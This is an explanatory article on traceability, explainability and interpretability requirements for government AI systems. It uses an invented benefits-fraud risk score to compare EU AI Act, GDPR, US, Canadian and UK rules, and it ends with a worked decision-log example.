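# Traceability, explainability and interpretability as design requirements for government AI systems

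## What the three requirements mean and why governments set them

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, screen travellers, choose tax returns for audit and draft letters to the public. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites 3,611 uses that US federal agencies reported in their 2025 inventory. Of these, 445 carry the label "high-impact", the federal term for uses that can seriously affect people's rights or safety.

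Rules for government AI systems often require three properties. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records, which data, model version, settings and people produced a given output. Explainability is the ability to give a particular audience an account of how a system reached an output. Interpretability is how far a person can follow a model's own workings and tell what its output means. Many writers treat the last two words as synonyms, and official bodies and engineers often distinguish them in different ways. How hard these properties are to achieve depends a good deal on the type of program.

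### From written rules to language models

A rule-based program applies conditions that somebody wrote down. If a regulation denies a benefit to anyone with savings above a set sum, a programmer types in the sum, and the program compares it with each claimant's savings. An official who wants to know why the program refused a claim can find the line of code and the paragraph of the regulation behind it.

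With a statistical score, an analyst chooses the inputs and a fitting procedure finds the weight for each one that best matches past cases. Take an invented benefits agency that wants to catch claims containing errors. Its model estimates the probability of an error in each claim, and the agency flags the claim for review by a caseworker when that probability exceeds 0.4. The invented formula is:

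log-odds = −3 + 0.1 × (months since last income report) + 0.5 × (address changes) + 0.004 × (income mismatch in euros)

The mismatch is the gap between the income a claimant declared and the income in other records. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, and the conversion back is p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). A claimant with zero on every input stays at −3, a probability of just under 5%. A claimant who last reported income 10 months ago, has moved twice and has a mismatch of 250 euros scores −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. That is a probability of 0.5, so the agency flags the claim. (The 0.4 threshold corresponds to log-odds of about −0.41.)

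Anyone can check this with a calculator, but the weights come from old case files, not a statute. Moving house twice is lawful, and it raises the score only because past claims with more address changes contained errors more often than otherwise similar claims.

A deep neural network also multiplies inputs by weights, but it has millions of them or more, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer adds up weighted outputs from the layer before, puts the sum through a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the errors on example cases are small. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) writes the aim as finding the parameters θ that minimise L(f(z; θ), y), where f(z; θ) is the prediction from input z, y is the correct answer and L measures the error. Nothing in that expression favours a function that a person could follow. In such a network, the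 effect of an address change can depend on every other input, so there may be no single number for it like the 0.5 in the agency's formula.

A language model is a deep network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It generates an answer piece by piece, computing probabilities for the possible next pieces and picking one, usually with some randomness, so the same request can yield different answers. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, contrasts this prediction of patterns with a traditional program, which applies rules supplied by its human designers. If a caseworker asks a language model for a recommendation and then for the reasons, the model generates both by the same process of prediction, so the reasons it gives may not match the computation behind the recommendation.

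The phrase "black box", usually applied to deep networks and language models, covers two different problems. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC separate them in the March 2025 draft of *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. A "closed box" is a system that gives outsiders access only to its outputs. An "opaque box" is one whose structure does not represent its decision process in an intelligible form, and the draft adds that millions of parameters do not usually count as intelligible. If a vendor sold the benefits score but kept the weights secret, the score would be closed but not opaque. A network is still opaque even if anyone can download its weights. A government can fix closure with a contract clause requiring disclosure, but even full disclosure does not remove opacity.

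### Rival definitions

Traceability came to AI policy from engineering. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines it as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" among items such as requirements, system elements and tasks. A security control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term more narrowly, to mean linking an action in a computer system to the entity on whose behalf the system took it. Policy texts use it more broadly. In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, calls for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions across a system's life, so that people can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. When the OECD revised its AI principles in 2024, it placed this text under accountability, while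 explainability is in a separate principle with transparency.

The final edition that ISO/IEC published in September 2025 defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Because the definition refers to a "given" audience, a system can be explainable to its developers but not to the people whose claims it scores.

Interpretability causes most of the confusion. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, ties explainability to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. In the framework, transparency concerns "what happened", explainability concerns "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the flagged claimant, the "how" is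 the sum −3 + 1 + 1 + 1. The "why", in this sense, includes the fact that 0.5 is the estimated chance of an error somewhere in the claim, not a finding of fraud.

In machine learning, "interpretability" usually describes the model itself. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a sparse decision tree, because a reader can see from the tree's structure how inputs lead to outputs. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties interpretability to the model's form rather than to the particular values it produces. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 took interpretability to mean understanding the model and its inner workings, whatever the specific output. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper drawing on work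 with Canadian industry, pairs interpretability with "how" and explainability with "why", the reverse of NIST's pairing. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* puts both questions under interpretability.

This matters when a contract uses the word. Suppose a ministry's tender asks for an "interpretable" system. Under NIST's definition, a supplier could offer a deep network with good guidance on what its scores mean. A machine-learning engineer would expect a model simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short points score or rule list. Either system would meet a respectable definition. ISO/IEC concedes that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency" and uses explainability as the umbrella term. Drafters also cannot take a precise test from mathematics, since *The Standard Interpretable Model* treats the formal conditions that make a model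 interpretable as an open question.

None of these definitions guarantees that an explanation is true. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by NIST researchers (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), separately requires that a system supply an explanation, that its audience understand the explanation, and that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The remaining principle is that a system should operate only within the conditions for which it was designed. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what actually caused the output, whether or not the output was right. If the benefits agency told the claimant that it had flagged the claim "because you moved twice", the explanation would be clear but not faithful, because it would leave out two-thirds of what raised the score from −3 to 0. The flag could still be right, since the claim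 might contain an error.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, an explanation may express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the information played any part in it. A supplier could therefore offer a reasonable argument for an output, unrelated to how the system produced it, and still call that argument an explanation.

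### One property without the others

NIST describes transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other. Traceability similarly supports explainability and interpretability but does not provide them. Suppose the invented agency replaces its formula with a deep network and keeps a full decision log, which records each output with its inputs, model version, time, result and any human action. An auditor can load the same version, enter the same inputs and get the same 0.5. The system is traceable, although nobody can follow how the network arrived at the number.

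Now suppose the agency keeps its simple formula but overwrites the income field every month and doesn't record when its analysts refit the weights. The formula is still readable, but in a dispute a year later, nobody can establish whether the mismatch was 250 euros on the day of the flag, or whether an address change counted for 0.5 or 0.3 at the time.

Even when no person can follow a model, an agency can also explain its output by running a separate method on the finished model. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and its faithfulness to the model has to be tested. Conversely, an interpretable model can go unexplained. Even if the formula is simple, the claimant has no usable explanation if the vendor's contract forbids the agency to disclose it, or if the agency's letter gives the result in log-odds and the claimant doesn't know what those are. A decision can also be explained but not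 traceable, as when a caseworker explains the flag well over the telephone but writes nothing down.

### Why public bodies owe more than firms

Some laws require private firms to give information about the reasoning behind their decisions. Phillips and colleagues cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's data protection regulation as examples. These duties apply to particular fields or kinds of data, whereas a public body has a general duty to give reasons. The European Union's *Right to good administration* (2016), Article 41 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, gives every person the right to be heard before an adverse individual measure and to see their own file, and obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. The article binds the EU's own institutions, but Fink and Gentile (2023) explain in *Article 41* that a general principle from the case law extends good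 administration to national authorities when they act within EU law.

Countries outside Europe also require agencies to give reasons for decisions. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act requires decision-makers to set out their findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them when a statute calls for written reasons (Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). The US Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to briefly state its grounds for denying a written application, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier denial. According to *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (Wang, 2026), an agency that refuses a licence under Chinese licensing law must explain why and tell the applicant about administrative reconsideration and litigation.

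A statement of reasons is a public body's account of the facts, rules and reasoning behind a decision. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) says that its core is the legal grounds, the relevant facts and how the two interact, and that its purpose is to let citizens understand the decision and so contest it. Under EU case law, the statement must also be clear enough for a court to assess whether the decision was legal.

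A model's output is hard to put in that form. Fink and Gentile imagine a traveller whom an AI system has labelled a security risk. If the border officer cannot tell which factors led to the label, the only explanation available is "because the AI system said so", which fails the standard. For the invented claimant, the flag only opens a review. If the caseworker then finds undeclared income, that fact and the income rule are sufficient reasons for the decision letter, without the score. But if the caseworker finds nothing definite and stops the payment because the score was high, the letter lacks such reasons, since a probability of 0.5 is neither a fact about the claimant's income nor a rule of law. The more weight officials put on the output, the harder it is to give adequate reasons, and a formal human sign-off does not remove this difficulty.

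In judicial review, US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes describes how the Supreme Court restated this rule in 2020: an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not add new ones, and courts suspect later reasons of being "post hoc rationalization". In machine learning, "post-hoc explanation" means only that the explanation method works on a finished model. The agency can run that method on the day of the decision and file the result. The courts object to reasons that played no part in the original decision, so an explanation's faithfulness to the model is a legal concern as well as a technical one. EU courts treat inadequate reasons as a defect separate from the substance of a decision, so an agency can lose a case over its reasons even when its decision was right.

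All of this assumes that a written statement of reasons is evidence that somebody reasoned, and language models cast doubt on that assumption. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, notes that generative AI may reliably produce reasons for results that another system recommended by matching past files. It cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who defends some rubber-stamping as a way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions with a tolerable amount of effort. The post contrasts his view with the idea that thinking is a duty officials cannot delegate. Samaha's argument has force where the stakes are low and the error rate is known. It is weaker where a claimant wants to contest a decision, because rebutting the stated reasons may not address what actually produced the result.

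Public bodies also have to keep records and disclose them. Caputo traces US administrative law back to 1887 and finds three recurring methods of overseeing expert agencies: moving authority between institutions, requiring reasons on the record, and forcing disclosure. He also describes the burden this oversight can create. A recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number, with 700,000 comments to process and a 200-page preamble. More documents do not automatically make a decision easier to understand, and a design requirement that produces only documents would have the same problem.

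The legal duties reflect a difference in position: a customer turned down by one bank can try another, but the benefits claimant has only one agency, which acts with the force of law. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* urges administrations to pursue AI in ways that uphold rights and set government use apart from private-sector incentives. The philosopher Seth Lazar goes further, according to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024). He argues that whoever governs through computational systems owes an explanation to the community as a whole, including a showing that the training data were appropriate evidence, because citizens must collectively judge whether the power is legitimate. Lazar's concern is not whether individuals understand their own results, but the duty to give reasons shows why that understanding is still necessary. A public report on the benefits model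 would not tell the claimant that a 250-euro discrepancy was on file.

### Who needs what

Phillips and colleagues hold that no single explanation suits everyone, and official guidance follows this view. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts NIST's framework to Canadian rules, calls for technical explanations for reviewers, plain language for affected individuals and summaries for oversight bodies. The table applies this idea to the flagged claim. The affected person is the one the agency is making a decision about, and the caseworker is the official who uses the system.

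| Audience | Question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Which facts about me counted, are they correct, and how do I object? | Plain-language reasons, the recorded values, the route of appeal |
| Caseworker | What does 0.5 mean, and when should I distrust it? | The meaning of the score, its error rates, the kinds of case it handles badly |
| Auditor | Does the system work as the agency reports, across thousands of claims? | Decision logs, model versions, test results, error rates by group |
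| Court | On what grounds did the agency act, and were they lawful? | The statement of reasons and the record as it stood that day |
| Developer | What produced this wrong score? | The model's internals, the training data, logged errors |

These needs can conflict. Phillips and colleagues point out that a detailed account may be accurate but useless to a lay reader, while a short one may be easy to understand but leave out much of the process. The relevant information is also split among different parties. According to the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, deployers may lack facts about the training data that only the developer has, developers may not know how a deployer uses their product, and the people affected may not know that an AI system is involved.

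For the affected person, contestability also differs from recourse. Contestability is the ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it corrected. If the 250-euro mismatch exists because an employer filed the wrong figure, the claimant needs to see that figure and reach someone who can change it. Recourse is the ability to get a different decision by changing one's own circumstances. If every figure is right, the claimant needs to know that a new income report would lower the score. A letter that serves one purpose can fail at the other. For example, advice to report income more often does not help a claimant whose file contains somebody else's wages.

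## What official rules require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, in both public bodies and companies. It divides duties between providers, which develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, which use it. An agency that builds and uses its own tool is both. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment, policing, migration and access to public benefits. The main exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

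The hypothetical benefits agency's score would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce or revoke them. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment. Providers cannot make this argument for systems that profile individuals, as the benefits score does.

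### What EU providers must build in

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it current. The documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them. Article 11 does not give people affected by the system a right to see the documentation.

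*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, covers traceability. It requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, or the deployer's own monitoring. The listed purposes do not include explaining an individual's result. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the match. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other high-risk systems should record.

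A log for the benefits score could therefore arguably comply if it recorded that the model ran normally and returned 0.5, even if it left out the 250-euro mismatch. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a claimant disputes a flag a year later, the agency may have lawfully deleted the entry.

A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 where people work with the system, because many serious failures arise in how staff delegate to it, oversee it and correct its mistakes. That is a demanding reading, since the article requires a record of the people involved only for biometric matches. But the paper is right that such logs have a practical weakness, because an entry can show that a caseworker clicked "accept"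 without showing whether the caseworker looked at the claim.

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider's instructions for use must be complete, correct and clear, and must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". So the provider must describe an explanation feature if the system has one, but the article does not clearly require systems to have one.

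Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid but does not prescribe any kind.

Together, Articles 11 to 14 require interpretability mainly in NIST's sense of knowing what an output means. A deep network could therefore meet them if its documentation is sound, its logs work and a trained caseworker knows when to distrust a score.

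### What the affected person can ask for in the EU

Article 86 of the Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that the decision has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. The test is the person's own view ("they consider"), so an agency cannot refuse simply because it sees no harm.

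The person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The second explanation overlaps with an ordinary statement of reasons, and it is not clear that either must describe how the model computed its output. Suppose the caseworker opens the flagged claim, finds undeclared income and cuts the payment. The agency could reply that a model selected the claim for review and that the caseworker then compared the declared income with an employer's records. That may well satisfy Article 86, even though the claimant never learns that two address changes raised the score. The agency might even argue that Article 86 does not apply, because it based the decision on the income records and not on the model's output.

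*What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, sets out the exclusions from the Article 86 right to an explanation. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity. Other EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 sets no deadline or format for a reply. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined under the Act, so the penalty for a poor explanation may vary by country.

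The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the EU law most likely to provide the same right already. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask whoever controls their data whether automated decision-making took place. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The controller normally has one month to answer. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "meaningful information about the logic involved" in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which concerned a credit score.

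The GDPR's requirement to give information about the "logic involved" comes closer to covering how a model works than anything in Article 86 of the AI Act. But the requirement is only certain to apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, because the text reads "at least in those cases". Officials are often involved in government decisions, so an agency can argue that the requirement doesn't cover a decision signed by a caseworker. Police work on criminal offences falls under a separate directive, whose right of access does not mention logic.

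AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues in an opinion that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. That seems correct for fully automated decisions. But Article 86 also covers decisions that an official takes with a model's help, which are common in public administration and which the GDPR right may not cover. The consumer federation BEUC, which campaigned for the new right, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is a stricter standard than the wording of Article 86 sets.

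### When the EU duties begin

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had wanted to link the start date to a decision confirming that standards were available. Parliament and the Council of member states chose fixed dates instead. Articles 11 to 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

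Systems already in use have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. An unchanged system for private users can therefore stay outside the Act indefinitely. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists a later deadline, 31 December 2030, for components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems, including its border and visa databases.

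Whether a government system can wait until 2030 depends on when its type and model was first sold or used, not when the individual copy was. If a vendor supplied one agency in 2027, another agency could install the same unchanged product in 2029 and still have until August 2030. Software an agency develops for itself also qualifies, because "putting into service" includes a provider's own use.

A significant design change ends the grace period. Replacing the benefits formula with a deep network would surely count, but refitting the weights every month is harder to classify. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider planned the change in its initial conformity assessment, and a system from 2025 never had such an assessment.

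The deadline also depends on whom the system is intended for, which the Act defines by what the provider specifies. A model built for benefits offices is clearly "intended to be used by public authorities", but a recruitment tool sold to any employer may not be, even if a ministry buys it. On a literal reading, that tool would have no final deadline, though a court might well reject such an odd result.

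It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The July 2026 regulation did not amend or postpone the article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an annotated copy of the provision, gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the right depends on output from a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the right applies from August 2026 because Annex III already identifies the systems, and because lawmakers left this date alone when they moved so many others. The counterargument is that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

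Article 111(2) strengthens the case that the Article 86 right to an explanation does not yet apply. Except for the Act's outright prohibitions, it limits when "this Regulation" applies to operators, including deployers, of older systems. Every Annex III system now in use predates December 2027, so on that reading Article 86 has no practical effect yet, and for an unchanged government system the right might not begin until August 2030. A court that wanted to protect the right could answer that the recital on the grace period concerns product requirements and certification, not people's claims to an explanation, but the restrictive reading still fits the wording better.

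The deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case is also postponed until December 2027, and people rarely ask about a system they do not know exists. Until then, a benefits claimant in the EU has the GDPR and the general duty to give reasons.

### US federal agencies

US civilian agencies follow memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The current one is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It classifies AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on continued eligibility for benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, for example by showing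 that the model's output is only a minor input to the decision.

Under M-25-21, agencies' internal policies should aim to advance the use of models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". The EU's Articles 11 to 14 contain no such preference. The memo's preference appears in a passage on updating IT policies rather than among the seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, and an agency that buys an opaque model does not have to record why a simpler one would not suffice. The memo also allows for opaque systems, since an agency that cannot access a vendor's code, model or data may test the system by querying it and observing the outputs.

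Traceability appears twice, in a narrower sense than the ability to reconstruct an individual decision. For an agency's AI strategy, it means being able to track and internally audit datasets and, where relevant, key metadata. For high-impact AI, agencies should develop processes that enable traceability in their ongoing monitoring "where possible". An agency could know where its training data came from and still be unable to show which income figure the model used for a given claimant.

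Under M-25-21, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memo's minimum practices do not require agencies to explain individual decisions or tell people that they used AI. A claimant could therefore have an appeal without any right under the memo to see the score or its inputs. Agencies remain bound by other laws, which may require them to give reasons. The Office of Management and Budget adds in a footnote that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public.

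M-25-21 has wide exceptions. It does not cover AI used in national security systems, and its minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must review the waiver every year and normally publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if, among other conditions, people can opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. Pilot participants may therefore learn more about the AI than people subject to the full system.

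M-24-10, the March 2024 predecessor to M-25-21, gave affected people more protection. For AI that affected rights, it required agencies to notify individuals of adverse decisions that resulted from its use, offer human consideration and a remedy, and provide an opt-out where practicable. It also called for plain-language public documentation. It was more cautious about explanation, requiring agencies only to honour existing legal duties to explain. A footnote acknowledged that an exact account of a machine-learning result might be technically infeasible, and suggested describing the data, the design and the context of the decision. Like M-25-21, M-24-10 created no general right to an explanation, but it did require the notice that prompts a person to ask for one. M-25-21 dropped that requirement.

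The Pentagon adopted its own five AI principles in February 2020, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". This means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and that methods, data sources and design documentation should be transparent and auditable. The principle combines traceability with interpretability. The department owes this duty to its own staff, not to the people its military systems affect.

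The department's January 2026 AI strategy instead calls for fast adoption of the newest commercial models and for contracts that permit "any lawful use". Its passage on responsible AI is about models' objectivity and freedom from vendors' usage restrictions, and does not develop the 2020 idea that personnel should be able to audit how a system works. Replacing models quickly makes that auditing harder, because each new version needs its own documentation and tests.

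### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or support an official who does, so it still applies when an official makes the final decision. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that yields an impact level from I (little or no effect, easily reversed) to IV (very high and irreversible effects).

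The duty to explain rises with the level. At the lowest level, a general explanation of common results can be enough, for instance on a web page. At higher levels, the department must give a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service, without waiting for a request. Since a 2023 revision, the directive has also specified that this explanation must cover the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria applied to them, the output and how to interpret it, and the principal factors behind the decision. For the benefits claimant, the explanation would have to include the 0.5 and what it means, which Article 86 does not clearly require. However, the directive is a government policy that binds departments through internal management, and it excludes national security systems.

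The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Article 22 banned solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions, whereas the new articles generally permit them, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People also keep the right of access to meaningful information about the logic involved. Government policy also requires central departments to publish records of their significant algorithmic tools, which describe each tool in general rather than its individual decisions.

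| Rule | Who gets what | Stage | Force | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Art. 11 | Authorities: technical documentation | Before sale, then kept current | Law; December 2027 for Annex III systems | Simplified form for smaller firms |
| EU AI Act, Art. 12 | Providers and deployers: automatic event logs | During use | As above | Minimum log contents for remote biometric identification only |
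| EU AI Act, Art. 13 | Deployers: instructions for interpreting output | On supply | As above | Explanation features only "where applicable" |
| EU AI Act, Art. 14 | Human overseers: means to understand, override and stop | Design and use | As above | No particular interpretation tool required |
| EU AI Act, Art. 86 | Affected person: the system's role and the decision's main elements | After the decision, on request | Law; start date open to argument | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in other laws |
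| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Affected person: meaningful information about the logic | On request | Law since 2018 | Tied to solely automated decisions; criminal policing excluded |
| Pentagon principle (2020) | Relevant personnel: understanding and auditable methods | Development and use | Internal policy | Nothing for the affected person |
| US M-24-10 (2024) | Affected person: notice, human consideration, remedy | After an adverse decision | Rescinded in April 2025 | Waivers; national security systems |
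| US M-25-21 (2025) | Affected person: human review and appeal | After the decision | Binds agencies; no public rights | "When appropriate"; waivers; pilots; national security systems |
| Canada's directive | Affected person: explanation that grows with impact level | With a refusal, at higher levels | Binds departments as policy | National security systems |
| UK GDPR, Arts 22A–22D | Affected person: information, a hearing, human intervention, a challenge | After the decision | Law since February 2026 | Only without "meaningful human involvement" |

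### The undefined word "meaningful"

Article 86, the GDPR and Canada's directive all promise the affected person something "meaningful", but none defines the word. Suppose the flagged claimant asks the benefits agency why the model selected the claim. The agency could reply that a risk model compares claims with past cases. It could list the three inputs and how much each added to the score. Or it could give a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have produced a different output. In this case, the agency would not have flagged the claim if the mismatch had been below about 149 euros and everything else had been the same. All three replies are true, but they differ greatly in what the claimant can do with them.

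Steptoe's summary of Article 86 describes the purpose of the explanation as giving people a basis for exercising their rights, an idea that comes from the Act's recitals. By that measure, the general reply about past cases fails because it gives the claimant nothing to check. The list of inputs passes if it includes the recorded 250 euros, which the claimant can compare with their payslips. The counterfactual is useful for recourse but weaker here, because it would not reveal that the employer had filed the wrong figure unless the agency also disclosed that figure. An agency could still defend a less detailed reply, since recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties.

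Canada's list of required contents leaves a department less choice about what to explain than the EU wording does, because the department must name the criteria and the "principal factors". But the list includes no test of whether the explanation is faithful. If a deep network produced the score, the department would have to use some method to find the principal factors, and the directive does not specify how accurate that method must be.

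The UK rules use "meaningful" differently. A decision counts as solely automated when there was no "meaningful human involvement", so the word determines whether the safeguards apply. Under the Act, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may specify in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful. If a caseworker approves two hundred flags an hour, the involvement is hard to call meaningful and the claimant should get the safeguards. If the caseworker spends ten minutes on each file but nearly always follows the score, the agency has a better argument that the safeguards do not apply, even though the score may have decided just as many cases.

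## How records make a decision traceable

Unless an agency keeps a record at the time, it cannot later establish whether a caseworker studied a flagged claim or just clicked it through, or how the system scored the claim. Suppose the invented benefits agency flagged a claim in March 2026 and suspended the payment, and the claimant contests this in 2029. By then the analysts have refitted the weights several times, newer figures have replaced the old ones in the income database, and the caseworker may have left.

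### What the record has to contain

An investigator needs the inputs as the model received them, along with a record of each value's source and the period it describes. The investigator also needs the model's weights, its settings and the code that turns raw files into inputs, since a fault in that code can change a score even when the weights stay the same. Data lineage, the history of the data, extends back to the past cases on which the analysts fitted the model. The record must also include the output, the threshold in force that day, what the official saw on screen, and what the official did.

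Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call for records from every stage of a system's life, from the decision to commission it through to later audits. They argue that faults often start outside the model, for example in the purpose an organisation uses it for. They also describe "unwitting opacity", where the people running a system never think to record a relevant step.

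Official requirements leave open much of what records must contain. Statement 4 of the Australian Government's AI technical standard requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability", but lists capturing inputs and outputs only as something this may include. Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most log contents unspecified. The European standard intended to add detail, EN 18229-1, is still a draft, according to the German engineering association VDE.

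An entry in the benefits agency's decision log could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Claim 48213, scored 12 March 2026, 09:14:07 |
| Months since last income report | 10 (claims database, report of 8 May 2025) |
| Address changes | 2 (population register, July and November 2025) |
| Income mismatch | 250 euros (declared: 1,400 euros for April 2025; employer record: 1,650 euros for December 2024) |
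| Model and code | Risk score 3.2, weights file 7c1e…; matching program 7.1 |
| Training data | Closed cases 2021–2024, copy of 3 February 2025 |
| Threshold | 0.4, in force since 1 March 2025, approved by head of review unit |
| Output | Log-odds 0, probability 0.5, flag |
| Caseworker's screen | Probability and the three input values, without dates |
| Caseworker's action | Opened claim 10:02:11; suspended payment 10:02:51; did not open employer record; wrote no note |
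| Integrity | Hash of previous entry b3d8…; hash of this entry e09d… |

### Following an input back to its source

When the claimant asks why the model flagged the claim, the agency can reply that each of the three inputs added 1 to the score. It can add that the claim would not have been flagged if the mismatch had been below about 149 euros. Both explanations describe the model accurately, but they assume the 250-euro figure is correct.

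A reviewer can see from the log that the 250-euro mismatch is wrong. The claimant declared 1,400 euros for April 2025, but the matching program compared that with the employer's record for December 2024, before the claim began. The employer's record for April is also 1,400 euros, so the true mismatch is 0. The log-odds become −3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = −1, and the probability is 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. That is below the 0.4 threshold, so the system should not have flagged the claim.

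A fuller explanation might also have exposed the error. If the agency's letter had given the employer's figure and the month it covered, the claimant could have spotted the mistake at once. But the agency can only print the month if its systems kept it. If a matching program passes on the number 250 and discards the two records it came from, no one can trace how the number was produced.

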